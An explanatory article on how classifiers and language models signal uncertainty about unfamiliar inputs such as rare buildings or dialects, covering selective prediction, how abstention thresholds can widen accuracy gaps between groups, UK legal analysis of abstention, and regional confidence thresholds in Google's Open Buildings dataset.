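# Whether AI models recognise unfamiliar cases: local buildings, crops, dialects and languages rare in their training data

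## How a model can signal that an input is unfamiliar

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of categories. It learns from examples that people have labelled, which come mostly from well-documented places and languages. Eventually it will be given a house, a crop or a way of speaking that those examples hardly cover. The usual protection is a confidence score, which is any number or statement that indicates how likely the system's answer is to be right. When the score is low, the case goes to a person instead. This helps only if the score falls on unfamiliar inputs, and falls further for wrong answers than for right ones.

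A classifier with only three labels, "detached house", "apartment block" and "warehouse", might be given a photograph of a round house with mud walls and a conical thatched roof, a common dwelling in much of rural Africa. It computes a raw score for each label, say 2, 0 and 1. It then applies a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This gives 67%, 9% and 24%, so the model returns "detached house". Because the percentages add up to 100 whatever the picture shows, the model would also return one of the three labels for a photograph with no building in it.

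Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so raw scores of −8, −10 and −9 give the same percentages as 2, 0 and 1. If low scores all round meant that the picture fitted none of the entries, the percentages would not show it. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising unlisted categories, writes the model's output as a probability for each class given that the input belongs to the list. Judging whether the input belongs to the list at all requires a separate score. A prompt can also force a model that writes text to choose from a fixed list. In *AI vs Human Expert Reasoning* (2026), for example, the prompt allows only six bands for a building's number of storeys.

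### Three situations that call for different warnings

If the training photographs include a dozen round houses among many thousands of rectangular ones, all labelled "detached house", the new photograph is an underrepresented case. Similar houses are rare in the training data, but the correct label is on the list. If the labels are instead meant as types of construction, and none covers thatched earth houses, the house belongs to an unknown class and all three available labels are wrong.

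Another difficulty is that an input can look ordinary but need a different answer from the one the model learned. In the training photographs, a long hall with a metal roof is nearly always a warehouse. In another district, families live in halls that look the same, and the right answer there is "apartment block". Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike those the model learned from. The term doesn't apply to this hall, because only the correct answer has changed.

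Whether a building is an underrepresented case or belongs to an unknown class depends on the list of classes as much as on the building. *Predicting building types and functions at transnational scale* (2024) puts "hut" and "trullo" (a dry-stone house with a conical roof, from southern Italy) under "Other building", together with sheds, garages and carports. A model that labels an inhabited trullo "Other building" is correct under this scheme, so no warning is needed, but a planner who uses the output to count homes will miss it.

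A confidence score is most likely to signal unfamiliarity when a case is underrepresented in the training data. The model has seen a few examples of such cases, the correct label is among its options, and having few examples tends to lower its confidence. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) gives the statistical reason: small samples are compatible with a wider range of conclusions.

When an input belongs to an unknown class, a model's confidence may fall, but it can also stay high. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. The model has learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, so if the aeroplane happens to share some of them, the model may label it with high confidence. Li and colleagues also tested an extra category for "anything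 else" in a network trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The extra category worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the listed categories. Someone who adds "anything else" to the building list would therefore have to guess in advance what sort of unlisted buildings the model will receive.

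No score computed from the photograph can help with the inhabited hall, because the same picture produces the same answer with the same confidence wherever it was taken. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this concept shift, where the labelling changes but the distribution of inputs does not. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for models that classify rows of data tables. It compares a batch of new, unlabelled rows with familiar ones. On ten datasets, they swapped the right answers around without changing the inputs, and accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten, the alarm's ability to tell changed batches from unchanged ones stayed within 0.03 of its baseline, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did better on the tenth only because the sampling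 had also slightly disturbed the inputs.

It is unlikely that every label would be different in a new district, but a model that sees only the photograph can't detect a smaller change either. It needs more information. Adding map coordinates to the input makes the unfamiliar location detectable, though the model still can't learn the correct local label from them.

### Where a warning can come from

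The easiest signal to obtain is the top option's probability, 67% for the round house. It measures how evenly the model divides its probability among the listed entries, not how unfamiliar the input is. A photograph of a house and a warehouse may split the probability between them even though both are familiar. Li and colleagues tested this signal on 14 image models trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed, but on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures passed too. The average was still above 60% when they used the highest raw score instead of the probability.

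A chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed list, but it builds its answer from tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model assigns each token a probability. That probability also depends on things unrelated to the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open language models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average token probability of the answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The order of the answers also changed, so rescaling the probabilities would not fully remove the difference. A threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore mean something else with another.

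Disagreement between answers is a second sign that an input may be unfamiliar. Engineers can train several models from different random starting points and check whether their answers agree, or ask one model the same question more than once. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that, on a collection of small photographs, averaging five separately trained networks separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods they compared. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested a very simple version for language models. They asked a multiple-choice question, asked it again with "I don't know" among the options, and discarded the answer if it changed. Across four small models and four sets of questions, this reduced wrong answers from 40% of all questions to 20%, but it also discarded right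 answers on about 9% of the questions.

Agreement between models is limited evidence that an input is familiar, however, because five networks trained on the same photographs can share the same gap. Li and colleagues add that as the familiar training data grow, the models that fit them become more alike, and uncertainty about which model is correct shrinks for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. More photographs of detached houses can therefore make disagreement a less reliable sign that a round house is unfamiliar.

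Another signal is an input's distance from the training data. Image classifiers convert each picture into a long list of numbers, its features, and a new picture whose features are far from those of all the training pictures may be unfamiliar. A comparable index for maps uses environmental measurements. Distance measures novelty more directly than the top option's probability does, but it depends on which features the model has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' features were close to those of the cats, and the distance measure separated dogs from familiar pictures with a score of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. The network had no features that distinguished dogs from cats because its training hadn't required them. Similarly, a building classifier that has only needed to count storeys and windows might give a round house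 much the same features as a detached one. Larger models trained on more varied pictures develop richer features and detect unfamiliar inputs better, though Li and colleagues found that improvement was slow where the new categories resembled the old.

Finally, a language model can state its doubt in words or as a percentage. This is the warning a layperson is most likely to see, but in small models it is often unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies components inside such models that push the stated figure up. These components respond to the model's chosen answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Explicitly allowing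 a model to answer "I don't know" does not help much either. In one of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, the second prompt moved only 2 of a model's wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to some other option.

Kim and Kang's results are less discouraging, because models stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 70% of the time. Stated confidence was therefore somewhat useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, even where its overall level was misleading. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and stronger ones may do better.

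### From a score to a decision

One way to act on a confidence score is selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and the remaining inputs go to a person or another process. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, and in 1970 Chow worked out when such a "reject option" is best used. In the standard definitions, given in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the model has an answer ŷ(x) and a confidence ĉ(x) for an input x. It answers if ĉ(x) is at least the threshold τ and otherwise abstains. Abstention covers any failure to answer, whether the model declines in its own words or a threshold stops it, and is usually called deferral when a person takes over. The same paper proves that selective prediction can widen gaps between groups.

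Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective error is the error rate among those. In conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels, "coverage" instead means how often the set contains the right label, which is called "set coverage" here. Coverage and selective error can both be calculated separately for each group of inputs, and doing so matters a great deal.

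In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 buildings, 950 are of common types and 50 are rare. The model gives an answer for 760 of the common buildings and gets 16 of those wrong. It gives an answer for 20 of the rare ones and gets 8 wrong. Surveyors then visit every building on which the model abstained and find that its answer would have been right for 95 of the common buildings and 18 of the rare ones.

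| | Common | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 760 | 20 | 780 |
| Coverage | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| Answered wrongly | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Selective error | 2.1% | 40% | 3.1% |
| Withheld | 190 | 30 | 220 |
| Withheld although right | 95 | 18 | 113 |

The overall selective error of 3.1% probably satisfies the city office that commissioned the survey, but the figure for rare buildings is 40%. The model's 8 wrong answers about rare buildings are confident errors, meaning that their confidence cleared the threshold. Nothing marks them as doubtful, so no surveyor goes to look. Owners of rare buildings also wait more often, because the model abstained on 60% of rare buildings and 20% of common ones. Some of that caution is justified, because the model is less accurate on rare buildings. However, 18 of the answers it withheld for rare buildings were right. Right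 answers withheld for low confidence are called excess deferral, and they make up 36% of the rare group and 10% of the common one.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal add the two kinds of failure together in a measure they call composite risk. For common buildings it is 11.7%, exactly the error rate the model would have had without a threshold. For rare buildings the threshold raises it from 40% to 52%. The measure treats a wrong answer and a needless visit as equally bad. Few offices would accept that, because a wrong entry in a register of earthquake risk may do far more harm than an unnecessary visit by a surveyor. But even if errors are given more weight, the threshold does no better on rare buildings than withholding the same number at random would on average. Without the threshold, the model would have been wrong about 20 of the 50 rare buildings. With it, the model answers for only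 20 and is wrong about 8 of them, which is the same error rate.

The failure here is in error ranking, the degree to which wrong answers receive lower confidence than right ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Suppose the model in the survey assigns 97% confidence to everything it answers and 51% to everything it withholds. The AUROC is then 0.87 for common buildings and 0.50 for rare ones. For all 1,000 buildings together it is 0.84, which hides the failure on the rare ones.

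Calibration is a different property, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The model is very well calibrated overall. Of the 780 answers it gives with 97% confidence, 756 (96.9%) are right, and of the 220 it gives with 51% confidence, 113 (51.4%) are right. But when it gives 97% confidence on a rare building, it is right only 60% of the time.

Correcting the confidence level for rare buildings would make it accurate on average, but would not separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave all 50 a confidence of 60%, it would be perfectly calibrated within the group, yet its scores would not show which 20 were wrong. Rabanser and Papernot argue more generally that a correction that moves all scores up or down while preserving their order selects the same answers at any given coverage, so selective error does not change. In their experiments,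 the most common correction of this type improved calibration considerably but hardly changed how well the model sorted right answers from wrong. They compare real models with a perfect ordering, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. The survey model gets 30 of the 50 rare buildings right, so with a perfect ordering all 20 answered cases could have been right. The shortfall of 40 percentage points comes entirely from the ordering.

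A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration in many subgroups at once. Rabanser and Papernot connect it with a practical test of whether a second model can predict the first model's mistakes better than the first model's own confidence does. In the survey, a second model could do this easily. If the rare buildings are the thatched ones, a program that checked only the roof could detect that "97%" was too high. However, the test requires labelled examples of rare buildings, and its result holds only for the conditions tested. When Rabanser and Papernot distorted the test pictures, or took tissue images from a different hospital, the models fell further below the perfect ordering and became, in the researchers' words, "over-confidently wrong".

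Rare groups have few labelled examples. A random check of 100 of the survey's 780 answers would include two or three of the 20 rare buildings. Even checking all 20 would leave the error rate uncertain, since 8 errors in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 64%.

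## An experiment in which abstention widened the gap between groups

In the hypothetical survey, the threshold made answers about common buildings more reliable but not answers about rare ones. Jones and colleagues found imbalances of this kind in five standard collections of photographs, X-rays and text. Stricter thresholds raised average accuracy in all five, but the group that started with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others, and in one collection its accuracy fell.

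### Five tasks with a misleading cue

Each collection contains a feature that usually goes with one answer but doesn't determine it. In Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water. A network can score well by recognising the water, but will then tend to fail on a duck in front of a forest. Jones and colleagues grouped the examples by correct answer and misleading feature, with groups such as "waterbirds on land". For the X-rays, they strengthened the link by selecting training images so that the presence of a medical device matched the diagnosis 90% of the time.

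| Collection | Task | Misleading cue | Smallest training group | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is a celebrity's hair blond? | Gender | Blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest drain | Fluid but no device | 5,467 of 112,100 |
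| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | 2,446 of 269,038 |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words such as "never" | Sentences that follow, with a negation | 1,521 of 206,175 |

The smallest group usually also had the lowest accuracy. The exception was MultiNLI, where accuracy was lowest on "neither" pairs that contained a negation word, which were not the smallest group.

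Jones and colleagues trained a standard network for each task without using the group labels and applied a single threshold to all groups. For tasks with two possible answers, they computed confidence as ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen answer. This gives 0 when p is 50%, 1.1 at 90% and 2.3 at 99%. A threshold on this score selects the same answers as an equivalent threshold on p. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and scores confidence by how stable the probabilities are. The pattern was similar but slightly worse.

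The clearest harm was on CelebA, where models tend to be least accurate on blond men. The network misclassified most of them even without a confidence threshold, and the more confident it was, the more likely it was to be wrong about them. This is probably because it treated male features as evidence against blond hair, which made it most confident where that misleading evidence was strongest.

On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others. It never rose by much except at very low coverage, where few answers remain and the estimates are noisy. On MultiNLI it rose steadily but slowly. As coverage fell from 100% to 50% of all inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

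A group that starts with more errors will normally end with more, so Jones and colleagues needed a fair comparison. At each threshold, they counted the right and wrong answers the model gave. They imagined drawing the same number of each at random from all its right and wrong answers, regardless of group. This "group-agnostic reference" removes the same share of errors from every group. In all five collections, the worst group did substantially worse under the real threshold than under the reference.

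The X-ray result matters most in practice. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest drain, so a patient who has the fluid but no drain may still be undiagnosed. A network that relies on the drain is least reliable for these patients, and a threshold does little to catch its errors about them.

### Why a stricter threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain the results with a quantity called the margin, which is the confidence of an answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. A confident right answer might have a margin of 2, a confident error −2, and a near-guess something close to 0. With the threshold at t, the model gives the right answers whose margin is at least t and the wrong answers whose margin is −t or lower. It abstains on everything in between. Its selective accuracy is therefore

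P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)].

Raising t removes right and wrong answers alike, and accuracy rises only if it removes a larger share of the wrong ones. Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions (bell curves) with standard deviation 1 and means of 1, 0.3 and −0.3. For 1,000 inputs in each group, moving t from 0 to 1 has these effects:

| Mean margin | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Selective accuracy |
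|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 841 → 500 | 159 → 23 | 84.1% → 95.6% |
| 0.3 | 618 → 242 | 382 → 97 | 61.8% → 71.4% |
| −0.3 | 382 → 97 | 618 → 242 | 38.2% → 28.6% |

In the group with mean 1, the threshold removes 86% of the wrong answers and 41% of the right ones. In the group with mean 0.3, it removes 75% of the wrong answers and 61% of the right ones. Accuracy improves in both groups, but the gap between them widens from 22.3 to 24.2 points. In the group with mean −0.3, the threshold removes 61% of the wrong answers and 75% of the right ones, so the remaining answers are less accurate than the full set.

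Jones and colleagues prove the same rule for any margin distribution, not only the bell curve, that is symmetric and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative probability is concave below the mean. Roughly, each further step out into the tail removes a larger share of what is left there. If more than half of a group's answers are right, its errors lie further out in a tail than its right answers do, so every increase in the threshold t removes a larger share of the errors and accuracy rises. If fewer than half are right, the right answers lie further out, and accuracy falls with every increase. Because average accuracy is nearly always well above 50%, the overall figure can improve while accuracy falls for a group below 50%.

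Real margins are often skewed, so starting above or below 50% accuracy does not reliably predict whether abstention will help a group. A group that starts above 50% still gains accuracy if its margins are skewed towards confident right answers, and one that starts below 50% still loses accuracy if they are skewed towards confident errors. The theory does not cover groups whose starting accuracy and skew would have opposite effects. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device were like this, because they started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors. Their accuracy first rose and then fell as the threshold became stricter.

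The theory also explains why gaps can widen while every group improves. If the example's groups with means of 1 and 0.3 are the same size, the weaker group's accuracy at t = 1 is 71.4%, whereas the group-agnostic reference would give it 78.8%. Jones and colleagues prove that the weaker group never beats the reference when the two groups' margins have the same log-concave shape and differ only in their means.

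The reason is easiest to see when the threshold is just above zero. It then removes only borderline answers, about half of which are wrong. A group gains most from this if it has many borderline answers relative to its errors. If both groups are right more than half the time, the weaker one can match the reference at every threshold only if

f_weak(0) / error_weak ≥ f_other(0) / error_other,

where f(0) is the density of margins at zero and "error" is the error rate without a threshold. In the example the left side is 1.0 and the right side 1.5, so the condition fails. Jones and colleagues also simulated many pairs of bell curves. The weaker group beat the reference in some of them, notably where its margins were less spread out than the other group's, but it did worse in most.

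### The same test on models trained on web images

The networks in the original experiment learned from the collections that contain the misleading cue. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, used Waterbirds to test three models that match pictures with text: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model trained on the public LAION collection, and SigLIP. They did not train the models further. They compared each picture with written descriptions, using either the two class names ("a photo of a waterbird") or the names of 200 species, which they grouped into the two classes. They measured confidence as the difference between the two classes' scores.

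| Descriptions | Model | Worst-group error, 90% → 70% target coverage | Overall error, 90% → 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | OpenAI CLIP | 57.2% → 60.8% | 27.9% → 24.6% |
| Class names | LAION CLIP | 73.0% → 78.6% | 37.2% → 34.7% |
| Class names | SigLIP | 51.2% → 52.7% | 14.6% → 10.3% |
| Species names | OpenAI CLIP | 30.6% → 24.0% | 12.6% → 6.9% |
| Species names | LAION CLIP | 30.0% → 21.4% | 10.0% → 5.0% |
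| Species names | SigLIP | 6.7% → 3.5% | 2.8% → 0.7% |

The results fit the 50% rule in all six rows. With class names, the worst group's error rate is above 50% and rises as the model abstains more, although the overall rate falls. With species names, the worst group's rate starts below 50% and falls. Both halves of the table use the same models and pictures, so changing the wording of the descriptions was enough to make abstention help the worst group instead of harming it.

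Whether abstention widened the gap in the species-name tests depends on the measure. For SigLIP, the difference between the worst group's error rate and the overall error rate shrank from 3.9 to 2.8 percentage points, but the worst group's rate grew from about 2.4 times the overall rate to 5 times. The difference in points is more useful to a city office that cares about the number of wrong answers in a group, and the ratio is more useful to someone in that group who wants to know how much less reliable the system is for them than for other people.

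Coverage was also uneven. With species names and a target coverage of 80%, coverage for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the overall figure. To test whether the background was responsible, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same bird, at the same size and position, onto different backgrounds. Switching between land and water changed the confidence score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching between two backgrounds of the same type. The comparison is imperfect because pasted pictures contain artefacts, but it supports the explanation that confidence partly depends on whether the bird and its background match.

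Using only the higher of the two class scores shrank the coverage gap to between 4 and 6 points. However, overall error rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, and the worst group's error rate did not clearly change. Better models don't reliably narrow the coverage gap. A larger version of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy from 84.5% to 95.0% but widened the gap from 13.3 to 31.8 points. With the larger LAION model, the gap narrowed from 22.0 to 9.1 points.

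### Training and thresholds that take groups into account

Since the harm comes largely from low accuracy before any threshold is applied, Jones and colleagues tried to raise that accuracy first. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the correct answers, and 56 pictures out of 4,795 hardly affect an average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, computes the average loss for each group and minimises the largest. Accuracy differed much less between groups in models trained this way. As coverage fell, accuracy in the worst group now rose consistently, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, though it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

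In MultiNLI, accuracy in two groups still dropped when the models answered only about 20% of all inputs. Jones and colleagues checked the 20 most confident cases from those groups and found that 17 had the wrong label in the dataset. Some apparent confident errors may therefore be labelling mistakes, a particular danger in small groups, where a few wrong labels can change the result.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. For a building model, someone would have to label the thatched houses before finding out that the model fails on them.

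A remedy that takes fewer resources is to leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on three language models with four to eight billion parameters. They first chose a single threshold meant to keep the error rate under a fixed limit. When the mix of groups changed, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds by topic and difficulty, two of the models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on a set of science questions, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, the same two models either stopped answering altogether or slightly exceeded the limit.

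Separate thresholds also need labelled data from each group. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 10%, a tester needs at least 29 answered examples with no errors. Salem and colleagues applied a broader group's threshold to any group with fewer than 30 examples, so the rarest cases are the least likely to benefit from separate thresholds.

### Misleading cues are not the same as rarity

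The small groups in Jones and colleagues' experiment were rare, but they also contradicted the cue that the network had learned. A round house may be rare without anything in the picture pointing strongly to a wrong answer. The experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of a misleading cue, although the MultiNLI results suggest that rarity is not the only cause, since the network did not do worst on the smallest group.

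Having few examples tends to lower confidence, so rarity alone should lead to withheld answers more than confident errors. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* gives a formula for cautiously estimating how common an attribute is in a subgroup. If none of three people has the attribute, the estimate is (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. If none of 100 people has it, the estimate is 1%. A system with a confidence threshold would therefore withhold answers about the small subgroup first. This can affect some groups more than others. In Adult, a widely used dataset of census records, 37% of non-white people belong to subgroups of 25 or fewer people who share every recorded characteristic, compared with 9% of white people.

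A neural network may be less cautious. It may apply a pattern from common cases to a rare one and assign its answer a high probability, as the networks did with the small groups in CelebA. The effect of a threshold on rare inputs therefore needs to be measured.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, tested an ordinary confidence threshold on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training photographs. The threshold worked substantially better for common classes than for classes with 20 or fewer photographs. The groups here were sets of classes, with no cue deliberately chosen to mislead the network, so rarity is enough to make a threshold work less well for one group than another.

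They also worked out which rule would minimise the average of the groups' error rates, counting each group equally. It divides each label's probability by a number proportional to its group's share of the answered cases. Suppose that 72% of all inputs are answered cases from common classes and 8% are answered cases from rare ones. The rule then gives a rare label nine times the weight of a common one, so it would choose a rare label with a probability of 20% over a common label with 80%. The rule also replaces the fixed threshold with one that varies from input to input. An approximation of this rule, which needs no retraining, reduced the gap on ImageNet-LT, but it makes more errors on common classes in cases like the one above. Because Narasimhan and colleagues define groups by label, a round house whose correct label is "detached house" would share a group with every other detached house,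 so their method would not help with it.

In Sahoo and colleagues' second dataset, NICO++, the groups differ but no cue ties them to an answer. It contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, including dim light, rock and water. As target coverage fell from 90% to 70%, OpenAI CLIP's error rate in the worst setting fell from 18.0% to 6.6%, and the other two models improved similarly. None of the three models had an error rate in the worst setting that was clearly above the group-agnostic reference, whereas on Waterbirds the worst group's error rate was clearly above it in five of six tests. The alternative score that had evened out coverage on Waterbirds raised the worst setting's error by 5 to 7 points on NICO++. For OpenAI CLIP, adding random noise to the original score would have worked at least as well.

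Abstention seems to do the most damage when something familiar in the input points to the wrong answer. A rare dialect that resembles a common one might be an example. Languages with little training data offer a more direct test of rarity, and a 2026 measurement applied the same threshold to 51 of them.

### Showing the prediction with a warning

In all these experiments, withheld answers are left out of the accuracy figures. In practice, somebody else has to decide those cases. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of handing uncertain cases to a human decision-maker. Under selective abstention, the decision-maker doesn't see the model's uncertain predictions. Under selective friction, every prediction appears, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. The researchers analyse both designs under United Kingdom law, using hypothetical systems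 that predict loan defaults and reoffending, but did not test either on people.

They object that abstention creates two tracks. Applicants whose predictions are certain get a decision assisted by the model, which is likely to be quicker and more consistent. The others wait for a manual review, where the decision depends more on which loan officer they get. Members of a group with thin or noisy credit records will be sent to manual review more often. Abstention also discards the prediction, which may be useful even when it is uncertain.

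Friction could also do harm, because flagging a prediction as uncertain could give a prejudiced lender a reason to refuse a loan that the model would have granted. Sargeant and colleagues worry about this more than about lenders following uncertain predictions. They cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour people who already have an advantage. In a partial precedent for friction, *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a reoffending score at sentencing only if written warnings accompanied it. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges more sceptical, because seeing the score still anchors their judgement.

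The legal argument rests mainly on indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. An uncertainty threshold is a neutral rule, so a claimant would have to show that it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that diversion to a less consistent process is enough. The organisation could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would have to explain why it hadn't chosen a less harmful alternative, such as better calibration, separate thresholds or friction. Friction is easier to defend because it keeps everyone in the same process and preserves the prediction, but it could still be unlawful if a particular system's flags led to biased overrides.

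This protection would cover only some of the people affected by unfamiliar inputs. Living in an unusual house or speaking a rare dialect is not itself a protected characteristic, so a claimant would have to show that the disadvantage falls on a protected group, such as an ethnic group.

Public bodies have a further duty to investigate. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body should ask a supplier about calibration within groups before buying a system.

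Data protection law gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does little but agree. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the safeguards for fully automated decisions, including the right to contest them, do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recording each flag, whether the reviewer agreed with the prediction, and why. Rabanser and Papernot warn of a more deliberate abuse, "strategic abstention", in which an institution cites uncertainty to defer decisions about people it would prefer not to serve.

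But abstention and friction both depend on the uncertainty score, so neither would have flagged the confident errors that Jones and colleagues found. People may even approve such errors more readily because they see no warning.

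## Satellite maps of buildings: one confidence score, different meanings by region

The networks that Jones and colleagues tested received one input at a time and either answered or abstained. A model that maps buildings from satellite images has to find the buildings first, and any building it misses gets no confidence score. Google's Open Buildings, a free dataset of building outlines (called footprints), includes a confidence score for every footprint, and Google advises users to treat the scores differently from region to region. *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which contained 516 million footprints in Africa. The current third version has 1.8 billion in Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Google Research's *Open Buildings* page.

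### From pixels to a scored footprint

Each pixel in the images covers 50 by 50 centimetres of ground. The model is a U-Net, a network that condenses an image into general features and then expands them to give each pixel a value, in this case the probability that it belongs to a building. The software keeps the pixels above a cut-off and joins those that share a side into building footprints. Each footprint's confidence score is the average probability of its pixels.

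With a cut-off of 0.5, a metal roof whose pixels all have a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9. A thatched roof might have one half at 0.7 and the other at 0.4. The software drops the half below the cut-off, and the remaining footprint scores 0.7, although the average over the whole roof is 0.55. If the whole roof is at 0.4, there is no footprint and no score. The score therefore leaves out the pixels the model was least sure about and can never fall below the cut-off.

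Annotators outlined 1.67 million buildings in 99,902 training images, with concentrations in East and West Africa. The test set has 80,672 buildings in 1,920 images from 47 regions, which included farmland, towns, cities, informal settlements and refugee camps. Sirko and colleagues also used self-training, in which one model labels new images and a second model learns from those labels. This improved results in every type of settlement.

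Self-training may help less with houses that the first model could not detect at all. More than 90% of the new images contained no buildings, so the researchers used that model to filter them until only about one in nine was empty. The filter would probably have removed images of villages that the model missed, because it would have classed them as empty.

Sirko and colleagues name several kinds of building that are hard to detect. A round thatched roof looks much like a tree from above, and they told annotators to check for paths, clearings and shadows. In rural and desert areas, buildings made of natural materials can blend into the ground. Some buildings are only six pixels, or three metres, across. The model did poorly around Timbuktu in Mali, where roofs contrast little with the sand. More training examples might help with such houses, but their rarity is only part of the difficulty,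 because the image contains little to distinguish them from their surroundings.

In two thinly populated test regions, in Sierra Leone and Mozambique, the model's results were low partly because human annotators had also missed some buildings. Finding one of these buildings counts as a false detection, so a model scores better by missing it.

### A threshold for each map cell

Two measures describe the errors in such a map. Precision is the share of mapped footprints that are right, so a precision of 90% means a selective error of 10%. Recall is the share of real buildings that appear on the map.

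Because precision at a given score varies by region, Sirko and colleagues calculated local thresholds. They used 0.9 million extra images from Google Maps' internal quality checks, each centred on a single detection, though not always one from their own model. An evaluator decided whether there was a building at the centre and, if so, outlined it. About one image in eight showed something else, such as rocks or vegetation. The researchers weighted the images to match the density of footprints in the dataset and divided the map into large cells. For each cell, they calculated the minimum score at which 80%, 85% or 90% of the footprints that met it would be right. A footprint counted as right if the area it shared with the hand-drawn outline was at least half of the total area the two covered.

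In *Sabu Raijua building import proposal*, a discussion among volunteers for the free map OpenStreetMap, a contributor quotes the thresholds for one cell in Indonesia as 0.651, 0.714 and 0.752. Google leaves every detection below 0.65 out of the published file, so anyone who uses this cell's data unfiltered gets a precision of only about 80%. Google Research recommends starting with the 90% precision threshold and having people review the footprints before adding them to OpenStreetMap.

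One global confidence threshold gives different error rates in different regions. In a hypothetical example, a town with metal roofs and a dry, rocky district with earth houses each have 1,000 buildings.

| Region | Threshold | Footprints kept | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.65 | 900 | 810 | 90% | 81% |
| Town | 0.70 | 800 | 760 | 95% | 76% |
| Town | 0.80 | 600 | 588 | 98% | 59% |
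| Dry district | 0.65 | 750 | 450 | 60% | 45% |
| Dry district | 0.70 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 40% |
| Dry district | 0.80 | 300 | 270 | 90% | 27% |

With a threshold of 0.70 everywhere, 5% of the footprints are wrong in the town and 20% are wrong in the dry district, where the model more often labels rocks as houses. Changing the threshold to 0.65 in the town and 0.80 in the dry district makes 90% of the footprints correct in both places. But it also widens the gap in recall, the share of buildings mapped, from 36 percentage points to 54, with 81% of buildings mapped in the town and 27% in the dry district.

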